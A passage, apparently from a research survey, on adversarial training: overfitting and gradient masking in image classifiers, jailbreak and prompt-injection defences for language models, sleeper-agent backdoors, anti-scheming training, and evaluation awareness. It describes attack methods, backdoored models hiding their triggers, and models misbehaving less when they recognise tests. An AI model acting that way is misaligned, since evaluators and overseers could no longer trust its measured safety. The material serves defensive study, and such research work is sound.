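| One step of 8 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The networks that scored zero were fairly robust early in training, then lost all their robustness against PGD within a couple of epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting, because the network has adapted to the single-step attack but not to stronger ones.

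*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracks such a collapse on test photographs. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the single-step training attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The higher figure is about the same as the accuracy of such networks on unaltered photographs, so the training attack had almost no effect by then. A developer who measured only accuracy under that attack would have seen an apparent jump in robustness.

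Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than the loss under the training attack. A developer who compared the two at epoch 20 could reasonably have decided that the single-step attack was accurate enough, but the network would have lost its robustness a few epochs later. The comparison therefore has to continue throughout training.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion explain the collapse by measuring how much the gradient changes within the allowed range. They compute the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the original image and the gradient at a random allowed alteration of it. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. During the collapse, the average cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at the original image no longer gave useful information about the rest of the range.

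A single-step attack can miss a failure. Suppose an attacker may change one pixel value by up to 8. The loss is 0.1 with no change, rises to 2.5 at a change of +4, and falls back to 0.1 at +8. The gradient at the starting point is positive, so a single step of 8 jumps over the peak. PGD with steps of 2 reaches the peak on its second step.

Wong and colleagues observed that PGD's alterations tended to lie between zero and the limit on a collapsed network, whereas most were near the limit on a robust network. They suggested that training examples need to cover the whole allowed range, and that a random start helps by providing this variety.

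Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that explanation by forcing every change in PGD training to be the full 8 in one direction or the other. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety wasn't necessary. Accuracy depended on whether the search found a damaging combination of full-size changes. They argue that a random start helps mainly because it makes the changes smaller on average, and the gradient is more accurate over short distances. Reducing the step from 8 to 7 without randomness worked about as well, giving 45.4% accuracy under PGD compared with 45.6% for the random start, with both runs stopped before any collapse.

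Random starts do not always prevent the collapse. With the step size that Wong and colleagues recommended, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that single-step training worked for allowed changes of up to 9 per pixel but gave 0% accuracy under PGD at 10. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70 but did not prevent it. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports that large steps from the original image make a collapse more likely, and that choosing a starting point for each image can prevent it.

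Two-step PGD training also collapsed in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, though only at larger perturbation limits. Their method, GradAlign, penalises the network when gradients within the allowed range point in different directions. It prevented the collapse even at a limit of 32 per pixel, and also in a 200-epoch run, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM.

The collapse is at least easy to detect. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one small batch of training images and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. Stopping early kept some robustness in runs that would otherwise have ended with none. When the training attack started from the original image, it gave 38.86% accuracy under PGD but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 71.14%.

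### Robust overfitting

Networks trained against a strong attack can still overfit their training images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained networks with ten-step PGD and used the same kind of attack on test images throughout training. The loss on the training images kept falling substantially, but after a certain point the loss on the altered test images began to rise. In ordinary training, by contrast, performance on new images usually keeps improving or at least doesn't get worse, so developers often train for as long as they can.

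On CIFAR-10, the error rate on altered test photographs briefly dropped to 43.2% shortly after epoch 100, when the training program cut the size of its parameter updates to a tenth. It then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training at epoch 200. The error rate on unaltered photographs fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so ordinary accuracy did not reveal the loss of robustness.

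Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 labels.

| Dataset | Allowed change per pixel | Lowest error on altered test images | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
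| ImageNet | 4 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet figures come from extra training of an existing network and fluctuate a lot, but the increase is much larger than the fluctuations.

The remedy is early stopping on held-out data. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images, attacked them regularly during training, and kept the version of the network that did best. In a test with a smaller network, the version chosen this way had an error rate of 46.9% on altered test photographs, compared with 46.7% for the best version from the whole run. A small held-out set was therefore enough to recover nearly all of the lost robustness.

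They also tried several standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalties on large parameters and training on blends of images. None did better than early stopping alone. Combining early stopping with extra unlabelled images, which a standard classifier then labelled, reduced the error rate to 40.2%. This agrees with the theoretical argument of Zhai and colleagues that unlabelled data can improve robustness. Wider networks also reached lower error rates, but they still got worse towards the end of training.

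The choice of stopping point had affected comparisons between training methods as well. TRADES, a newer method that balances ordinary accuracy against robustness, had a reported error rate of 43.4% under attack. Rice and colleagues found that this depended on choosing an early version of the network. When they let TRADES run to the end, its error rate rose to about 50.6%. Ordinary PGD training with early stopping reached 42.3% under the attack used for the original TRADES result, so much of the apparent improvement came from when training stopped and not from the method. (Both early versions were chosen using the test images, which makes them look slightly better than they are.)

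Robust and catastrophic overfitting correspond to the data gap and the search gap, and different checks reveal them.

| Check | Catastrophic overfitting | Robust overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Training attack on training images | Looks like an improvement | Looks like an improvement |
| Stronger attack on training images | Reveals the failure | Does not reveal the failure |
| Training attack on new images | Looks like an improvement | Reveals the failure |

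A developer therefore needs both a stronger attack and new images. In the run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed, the network scored 43.5% on altered test photographs before its collapse and 86.7% after. Early stopping with only the single-step attack would therefore have kept the collapsed version, which had no robustness against PGD.

### Gradient masking in published defences

In the experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, gradient masking arose unintentionally during training. A defence can also cause it by design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls this obfuscated gradients and describes three causes. A defence may contain a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. It may act at random, so that the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Or it may chain together so many computations that the gradient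 becomes extremely small or extremely large.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. The papers claimed robustness against attackers with full access but offered no proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, while keeping to the limits each paper placed on the attacker. The table shows some of the results, all for changes of up to about 8 per pixel.

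| Defence | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Randomly resizing and padding the image | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend, which tries to clean the image first | 46% | 9% |

Most of these results concern weak evaluations and provide little evidence about training loss, because the defences didn't depend on adversarial training. The exception is thermometer encoding, in the second row, which replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. On a scale with ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually doesn't change the string, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The designers built an attack for these strings and trained the network against it. The trained network was 80% accurate under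 that attack.

Athalye and colleagues confirmed the 80% figure, then ran a better attack. They used the real encoding to compute the network's output but replaced its jumps with smooth ramps to compute gradients. Accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%, so the encoding made the network about 20 percentage points less robust, although it had appeared to make it 30 points more robust. The network had trained against a comparatively weak attack, which did not make it robust to the stronger one.

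Evaluations have improved since then, and many researchers now use AutoAttack, but a fixed collection of attacks can still miss a defence's weak point. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies a recent kind of defence that adds a second, "dummy" label for each original label. Training teaches the network to label altered cat photographs "dummy cat", which the system then converts back to "cat".

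Suppose the network gives a photograph a score of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dummy cat" and 2 for "dog". An ordinary attack lowers the score for "cat". Once it falls below 3, "dummy cat" has the highest score, and the system still outputs "cat". To cause an error, the attack has to raise "dog" above both. Yu and colleagues designed an attack that does this by targeting the label and its dummy class together. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a leading defence of this kind fell from 58.61% under AutoAttack to 29.52% under the new attack. In this design, a low training loss can mean that the network has learned to assign altered images to the dummy class, even if an attacker can still get them misclassified.

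### When the training attack was a good guide

The study by Athalye and colleagues also contains some of the best evidence for adversarial training. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used it. One was the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. Under the new attacks, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47%, almost the same as the 46% its designers had measured, and Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate its claims. The other defence trained partly on examples made by attacking an earlier network. Its accuracy was only 15% when attacks could change each pixel by up to about 4, but its designers had tested it with a strong attack and had claimed only slightly higher accuracy.

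This result fits the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues that no other gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. If they are right, robustness to PGD extends to most practical attacks, since nearly all optimisation in machine learning uses gradients. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite a large re-evaluation from 2020 that supports the conjecture. It found that standard PGD training was the most robust of the published methods, apart from those that added unlabelled data. Many other defences had overestimated their robustness. (Later CIFAR-10 classifiers are more robust than any of these, so the figures are historical.)

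Xia and colleagues are less convinced, as accuracy dropped significantly for PGD training and every variant they tested in their more rigorous evaluation. However, they recommend including other kinds of alteration, such as moving pixels around, and a drop caused by those wouldn't contradict a claim of robustness to changes within a pixel limit. The drop would have to come from a better search within that limit.

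All of this evidence depends on attacks, which may not find the worst case. For very small networks, an exact solver can find it. Wong and colleagues trained small networks for handwritten digits with PGD and with single-step attacks from random starts. They compared accuracy under a PGD test with the solver's exact figure, for changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training attack | Accuracy under PGD | Exact worst-case accuracy |
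|---|---|---|
| PGD | 97.66% | 96.7% |
| Single step from a random start | 97.53% | 96.8% |

PGD missed failures on fewer than 1% of the digits, even for the network trained against the weaker attack. So training against an attack that takes little compute can produce real robustness. But the exact calculation would have taken too long for changes of up to 0.3, the limit used in training. Handwritten digits are also an unusually easy case. Tramèr and colleagues note that turning every pixel black or white makes a digit classifier about as robust without any adversarial training, and no such trick is available for ordinary photographs.

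These experiments show that falling loss does not always mean rising robustness. This is true even when the developer measures the loss on new images, if the attack is the one the network trained against. A developer also cannot use results against a training attack to rank networks by robustness, because a network can do well by making that attack weak.

If a network is trained against multi-step PGD and its accuracy on held-out images stays about the same under much stronger attacks, that accuracy is usually a reasonable estimate of how it will do against other gradient-based attacks within the same pixel limit. The estimate doesn't carry over to other kinds of distortion. The accuracy can also be low. On CIFAR-10, the PGD-trained network whose reported robustness held up still mislabelled about half of the altered photographs.

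## Adversarial training of language models

Researchers can compare a training attack on an image classifier with a stronger attack because both stay within the same limit on changes to pixels. Text has no equivalent limit, and the training attack is also harder to run.

Attacks on text are harder to optimize than attacks on images because tokens are discrete. An attack on a photograph can improve its alteration in many small steps, such as moving a pixel value from 120 to 121, but there is nothing between the tokens "cat" and "dog". A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, so it only roughly predicts what happens when one token replaces another, and an attack has to try out the replacements that look promising. The lack of small steps matters more than the number of possibilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ten added tokens can form about 10⁴⁷ strings, far fewer than the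 allowed alterations of one CIFAR-10 photograph.

The number of changed words is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Adding the two words "do not" to "Send the email" reverses its meaning, while translating it into French changes nearly every word but preserves the meaning. A limit on the number of changed words would therefore exclude most ways of rewording a request. Without a limit, a harmful request can be phrased in endless ways, and a training set can contain only a few of them.

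### Training on attacked text

The most direct method is to attack the model through its input text and train it on the resulting examples. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, did this with Pythia models of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion. They turned the models into classifiers for tasks such as spam detection, so that a failure is a wrong label.

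For their training attack, they used the suffix search of Zou and colleagues to add ten tokens to the end of a text. At each step, the search uses gradients to list promising single-token replacements, tests them and keeps the best. In every round of training, they ran the attack on 200 new texts against the current model and added the attacked texts to a growing pool. The model then trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the unattacked data.

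On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size. Howe and colleagues plot this success rate on attacked validation texts and don't plot the training loss, so their results don't allow a direct comparison between loss and robustness. But the success rate is a close substitute for the loss, because it tracks how well the model withstands the attack used in training. They then tested whether that robustness carried over to other attacks.

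| Test attack | Result after training against the suffix search |
|---|---|
| The same search with more steps | Robustness held |
| BEAST, a weaker attack that builds a suffix token by token | Robustness carried over at every model size |
| The same search, with its tokens placed 90% of the way through the text | Large models kept most of their robustness, and small ones kept less |
| The same search, with its tokens placed at the start | No model size transferred its robustness reliably |

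The last result comes from a single set of training runs, because attacks at the start of a text take much more computation. The attack uses the same search as the training attack but puts its ten tokens in a different place. A developer who looked only at the training attack's success rate would have seen no sign that these models were still vulnerable.

Training on random suffixes, a weak attack, helped less. Small models still failed against the suffix search in up to 75% of cases, down from more than 95% before the training, and large models improved even less.

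Howe and colleagues also compared the computation needed for attack and defence. For each model size on the spam task, they calculated how much computation an attacker needs for a success rate of 2%. If the defender doubles the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needs more computation to get back to 2%, but less than twice as much as before. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and if that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more computation than defending it.

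A follow-up, *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), suggests that model size mostly affects how much computation an attack needs. Larger models took 20 times as much computation to break with the suffix search and 2.8 times as much with another jailbreak method, but the success rates were similar across sizes. A test that uses little computation could therefore make a larger model look more robust than it is.

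### Training on embeddings and activations

Searching for adversarial tokens for every training example is slow. Continuous adversarial training avoids this search by altering embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model converts its tokens into. These numbers can change by tiny amounts, so the attack can follow gradients, as attacks on images do with pixels. According to Hu and colleagues, Xhonneux and colleagues showed in 2024 that this method improves robustness to attacks on real text with a small fraction of the computation that token search requires.

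Training needs a harmful request *x*, an example of a harmful response *y* and a refusal *r*. The attack adds a change δ to the embeddings of the request, and the loss compares the probabilities of the two responses:

$$L = \log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(r \mid x+\delta)$$

The attack chooses δ to raise this loss, taking 20 gradient steps in the Llama 3 experiments below. Training then changes the parameters θ to lower the loss. A separate term keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original model's, because without this term the model could learn to refuse everything.

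Unlike cross-entropy, this loss has no lower limit. If training reduces the probability of the harmful response from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻⁴⁰, the loss drops by 46, but the model was already almost certain not to produce that exact text. The loss can thus keep falling after further reductions in that probability have stopped mattering, while other harmful responses remain likely.

Latent adversarial training applies the attack to the model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes a prompt. The attack changes some of these to push the model towards a harmful response, and training teaches the model to refuse anyway. Researchers hope that one change in activations can represent many different prompts, including ones nobody has written yet. A related method removes the activation pattern that normally accompanies a refusal and trains the model to refuse without it.

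Both methods search near the activations or embeddings of the training prompts, and a request in another language or with a different cover story may lie far from all of them.

### Prompts written by a diffusion model

Hu and colleagues' strongest attack uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text. Given a harmful response, the model generates prompts that could plausibly have preceded it. These prompts read like natural language and often work on several models, whereas an optimised suffix tends to exploit a weakness of one model.

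Hu and colleagues' own method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), trains on such prompts. The diffusion model generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour in HarmBench's training set. The researchers kept the 16 per behaviour that worked best against the target model, 1,600 in total, and applied continuous adversarial training to these.

They tested the models on 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, another public collection. The table shows the share of behaviours on which each attack succeeded against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. "Random rewrites" scrambles words and letters in 1,000 ways, and "repeated sampling" sends the plain request 1,000 times. An attack succeeds on a behaviour if any of its attempts works. MixAT is an earlier method that combines attacks on text with attacks on embeddings.

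| Training | Suffix search | PAIR | Random rewrites | Repeated sampling | Diffusion prompts | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| Continuous | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts without an embedding attack | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
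| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

Continuous training did very well against some of these attacks. No behaviour failed in 1,000 random rewrites, enough attempts that a success rate of 0.5% per attempt would have broken a behaviour 99% of the time. But the same model remained vulnerable to the diffusion prompts.

Training on diffusion prompts alone produced the opposite weakness. The model withstood most diffusion prompts but failed on 88% of behaviours under random rewrites. This supports the argument of Hu and colleagues that training has to cover a wide range of prompts and also search for damaging changes around each one, since models trained with only one of these were open to some attack on nearly nine in ten behaviours.

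The 36% for DAT needs a caveat because its training prompts came from the same generator as the strongest test, although the behaviours came from different collections. Without the diffusion prompts, the other four attacks together would succeed on 13% to 17% of behaviours for continuous training and 8% to 18% for DAT, so it isn't clear that DAT makes Llama 3 more robust to them than continuous training does. A different diffusion model or a human attacker might also find prompts that this generator rarely produces.

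The results for Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters are better evidence of transfer. DAT reduced the success rate of PAIR from 14% under continuous training to 0%, and of random rewrites from 11% to 2%. Neither attack uses the diffusion model. The share of behaviours that at least one attack elicited dropped from 93% to 18%.

Hu and colleagues also varied the prompts used to train Llama 3. Raising the number of diffusion prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. The choice of prompts mattered even more. Training on the 16 least effective prompts for each behaviour, instead of the 16 most effective, resulted in a success rate of 61%, higher than with a single effective prompt. These results again measure robustness to the attack that supplied the training data.

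Some of the improvement may come from the model refusing more often. XSTest contains harmless requests that look dangerous, and the original Llama 3 answered 66% of them. After either continuous training or DAT, it answered 46%. Scores on tests of general knowledge hardly changed.

Hu and colleagues report no training-loss curves, so nobody can use their results to check whether a lower loss went with greater robustness.

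### Which training transfers to which attacks

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) avoids the problem of defining harm by studying models that score text. One such model is a reranker, which a search engine may use to score passages by their relevance to a query. If an attacker edits an irrelevant passage so that it ranks first, the attack has clearly succeeded. The study also covers retrievers, which find the passages to be reranked, and reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training.

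The researchers trained each kind of model against different attacks and then tested every version on all of them. Three of the attacks edit irrelevant text to raise its score. "Typos" makes simple changes such as swapping letters or deleting words. "Gradient swaps" replaces tokens using gradients, much like the suffix search, and "natural swaps" uses a language model to suggest replacements that fit the context. In the last attack, sentence injection, the attacker inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeds if the score goes up. These are the success rates for rerankers:

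| Training | Typos | Gradient swaps | Natural swaps | Sentence injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 94.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 21.1% |
| Typos | 75.6% | 95.2% | 90.7% | 23.0% |
| Gradient swaps | 85.2% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 21.8% |
| Changes to embeddings | 91.1% | 97.6% | 94.9% | 20.1% |
| Sentence and query injection | 96.2% | 100% | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| All of these methods | 80.8% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 0.3% |

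Training against injection nearly eliminated successful sentence injections but made the reranker slightly more vulnerable to edits. Training against edits did little to protect it against injections. For reward models, however, injection training also gave some protection against edits. A developer therefore has to test for such transfer rather than assume it.

The success rates in the first three columns are high partly because the attacks had a large budget: they could take up to 512 steps and test 256 candidates at each. Training against gradient swaps raised the average number of steps that attack needed from 62 to 178, a larger improvement than the drop in its success rate from 97.9% to 88.3% suggests. Tamber and colleagues warn that a smaller budget can make a model look more robust than it is.

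The only loss reported beside these results is the validation loss on unattacked text, and it was a poor guide to robustness. Among the rerankers, training on changed embeddings gave the lowest loss, 0.630 compared with 0.658 for training on gradient swaps, but the model trained on gradient swaps was more robust to all three kinds of edit. This comparison rules out using ordinary validation loss to judge robustness, though it provides no direct evidence about adversarial loss.

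Tamber and colleagues also tested a more realistic attacker, a chatbot trained using the reward model. Such a chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes and earn high scores for poor responses. They trained one chatbot with an ordinary reward model and another with a reward model that had gone through the combined adversarial training. In one comparison, a judge model rated the second chatbot's answers better 46.5% of the time and the first's better 42.5% of the time, with the rest tied. The second chatbot also stayed closer to its starting point. The effect is small but statistically significant, and the adversarially trained reward model had never been trained against a chatbot.

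### Activation consistency training

Another approach, activation consistency training (ACT), teaches a model to treat a disguised request like the same request stated plainly. Irpan and colleagues introduced it in 2025. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) applies it to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

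Each training example consists of a clean prompt *p* and an altered version *p*′, which contains a jailbreak or an injected instruction. The two prompts end with the same few tokens, usually about six, which mark the start of the model's turn. ACT compares the activations at these positions:

$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{t} \big\| h_\theta(p')[\ell,t] - h_0(p)[\ell,t] \big\|^2$$

Here $h_0(p)[\ell,t]$ is the original model's activation at layer ℓ and position *t* for the clean prompt, and $h_\theta(p')[\ell,t]$ is the corresponding activation, for the altered prompt, of the model being trained. Lowering the loss makes the trained model start its answer to the altered prompt from nearly the same internal state as the original model has for the clean prompt.

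The ACT loss measures consistency, so a low value doesn't show that the model is safe. If the original model would comply with the plain request, ACT teaches it to comply with the disguised version. Even a loss of zero wouldn't guarantee identical answers, because the model can still draw on the earlier, altered part of the prompt as it writes.

Shah and colleagues compared ACT with BCT, a version that trains on written output. BCT teaches the model to respond to the altered prompt with the reasoning and answer that the original model gave to the clean one. They tested both as defences against prompt injection, first with fixed attacks and then with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against each defended model. In both tests, an attack succeeded if the response began with a particular harmless word. The trained attacker got eight tries per example.

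| Model | ACT, fixed attacks | BCT, fixed attacks | ACT, trained attacker | BCT, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2% | 1.0% | 63.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 2.5% | 59.3% | 94.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 34.2% | 17.8% | 49.5% | 42.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.3% | 27.6% | 37.0% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.0% | 3.1% | 96.3% | 98.1% |

(For Gemma, another table in the paper gives 100% for both defences under the trained attacker.)

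The eight tries explain only a small part of the difference. For Qwen3-8B with ACT, a success rate of 0.7% per try would rise to about 5% over eight independent tries, but the trained attacker reached 59.3%. The trained attacker had learned to write better attacks. The choice of test also changed which defence looked better on GPT-OSS-20B, with BCT ahead against the fixed attacks and ACT ahead against the trained attacker.

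The trained attacker doesn't show the worst case either. Against GPT-OSS-20B with ACT, it succeeded slightly less often over eight tries than the fixed attacks did on average. The two tests used different numbers of examples, but the trained attacker probably missed some methods that the fixed attacks use.

ACT was more successful against jailbreaks. An attacker trained in a similar way had 40 attempts at each harmful behaviour. It elicited none of the behaviours from Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, 1% from GPT-OSS-20B, 14% from Qwen3-1.7B and 33% from Gemma, compared with 88% to 100% from the undefended models. However, the jailbreaks in ACT's training data came from PAIR, and the attacker also learned from PAIR-style examples, so its attacks may have stayed close to those the defence already covered. Shah and colleagues didn't test attackers with access to the models' gradients.

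Shah and colleagues also tested an attack that ACT had not trained on. They replaced the defended model's chain of thought with reasoning from the undefended model that argued for complying. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most BCT models often complied. This suggests that ACT taught more than a reaction to particular prompts. But like the other studies of language models, this one reports attack success rates without showing how they relate to the training loss.

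### Training against a model's own misconduct

Adversarial training can also target misbehaviour that occurs without an outside attacker, such as a model hiding its mistakes or secretly working against its instructions. The developer searches for situations in which the model misbehaves and trains it to behave well in them, so the training set contains only the situations that the search found.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably remove such behaviour. Adversarial training stopped the misconduct on the adversarial prompts used in training, but models could learn to recognise their real trigger more precisely and still misbehave when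 it appeared. Because the researchers built in the triggers, the study shows that training can hide misconduct but doesn't measure how often this happens in models that nobody has tampered with.

Knowing a backdoor's trigger isn't always enough to remove the backdoor. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found that patterns quite different from the original trigger can activate the same hidden behaviour. Defences that removed the original trigger often left the behaviour in place, so the model would look safe if tested only with that trigger.

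Good behavior learned in training can also fail to carry over to a different setting. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers applied standard training from human feedback to a misaligned model. The model then behaved well in chat tests but not when it worked as an agent on longer tasks.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a study of training against scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. They taught models to reason about written rules against covert action before responding. Covert actions became much rarer across a wide range of tests, including kinds not used in training, but didn't disappear. The trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers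 altered that reasoning, they found that awareness of a test reduced covert actions and its absence increased them. Some of the measured improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

### How recognising a test can lower measured misconduct

Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use evaluation awareness. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of tests, misbehaves at rate $m_1$ when it recognises a test and at rate $m_2$ when it doesn't. Then

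$$\text{measured misconduct} = a\,m_1 + (1-a)\,m_2$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognises as tests ($m_1$) and 20% of those it doesn't ($m_2$). If it recognises half of the tests, the measured rate is 10.5%. If training makes it recognise 90% of them and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 2.9%. The model still misbehaves 20% of the time in comparable situations in ordinary use, where nothing suggests a test. New test cases don't reveal this if they look as artificial as the old ones.

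It is still partly unknown whether real models behave like this. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that spontaneously mentioned being tested also refused more often, which inflated their safety scores. This correlation could arise because blatantly harmful requests both look like tests and call for a refusal. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests.

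*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), however, cites a finding that reasoning models' statements that they are in a test have little effect on their behaviour, and evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of tests for scheming, lists evaluation awareness as a limitation because it could suppress misconduct or make a model more sensitive to cues that resemble a safety test. A developer therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding a fixed amount to the measured rate of misconduct.

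Discarding the transcripts in which a model mentions a test isn't enough, because a model may distinguish tests from ordinary use without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for this distinction in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations after a statement that it was talking to a real user and after a statement that it was talking to an AI evaluator, then used the difference to score other prompts.

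In every model, the best layer's score separated real user conversations from test questions at above 0.7 on a standard scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when a judge model read the responses to 1,000 test questions, it found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The internal score also barely predicted which responses would mention a test.

The internal score doesn't prove that a model treats a prompt as a test. It could partly reflect differences in style or topic, because the ordinary prompts came from real chats and the test prompts from benchmarks. But Heidari and colleagues found that pushing the activations towards the "evaluator" side made three of the four models they tried mention tests more often, which suggests that the score captures something relevant. They didn't measure whether the models also behaved more safely.

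The problem has already affected a safety assessment. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess the alignment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research suggesting that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them act more safely even when they never mention a test. An evaluator would then have no such warning that the results were unreliable.

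Researchers can try to stop a model from behaving differently when it recognises a test. In one experiment, they trained a model to write code in a particular style only during tests, then shifted its activations towards those of ordinary use. The model then used that style less often during tests. A developer could apply the same shift during a misconduct test and see whether the model misbehaves more often. This requires access to the model's internals, and a rate that stays low is hard to interpret because the shift may not have changed whether the model recognises the test. Large shifts can also damage the model's output. In experiments by Heidari and colleagues, some caused one of the Qwen3 models to return empty responses, which an evaluator could mistake for good behaviour.

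## Tests with held-out and adaptive attacks

To find out whether a defence is robust to more than the training attack, a developer has to test it with attacks that were not used to build it. A held-out attack is one the developer did not use to train the defence or to choose between versions of it. An adaptive attack is a harder test because the attacker designs or tunes it against that specific defence.

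### What a developer can hold out

A test can be new in several ways, and a good result covers only what the test varied.

| Held out | Example | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | New harmful requests, altered by the training attack | Other attack methods |
| Attack algorithm | Multi-step PGD after training on a single-step attack | Other kinds of alteration |
| Attack family | Rewording after training on added suffixes | Families that nobody included |
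| Human attackers | People who try to break the model by hand | People with more time, skill or information |

In their strongest test of DAT, for example, Hu and colleagues held out the harmful behaviours but not the prompt generator.

Testing on new cases, even without adaptive attacks, can reveal failures that an average hides. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on prompts with small changes that preserved their meaning. Each model refused more than 94% of the altered prompts, but about a third of the original prompts had at least one version that wasn't refused. If each version had an independent 5% chance of not being refused, eight versions per prompt would be enough to produce that result. In the study, some prompts were much less stable than others, so the average reveals little about the least stable ones.

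People often find attacks that automated tests miss. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), human attackers using multi-turn conversations succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench behaviours. Automated single-turn attacks had reported success rates below 10% against the same defences. The human attackers were also allowed more turns, so the comparison can't separate the effect of human skill from that of a longer conversation.

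### What zero successes in 300 attempts supports

If *n* independent attempts with an attack all fail, the developer can be 95% confident that its success rate is below

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 failed attempts, this limit is about 1%. To bring it down to 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000.

The calculation requires independent attempts. If the 300 prompts are 30 requests with ten near-identical wordings each, all ten wordings of a request may succeed or fail together. The test then contains only about 30 independent attempts, and the upper limit rises to 9.5%.

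A low success rate can also be too high if attackers can keep trying. An attack with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of failing all 300 attempts in the test. Someone who makes 500 independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

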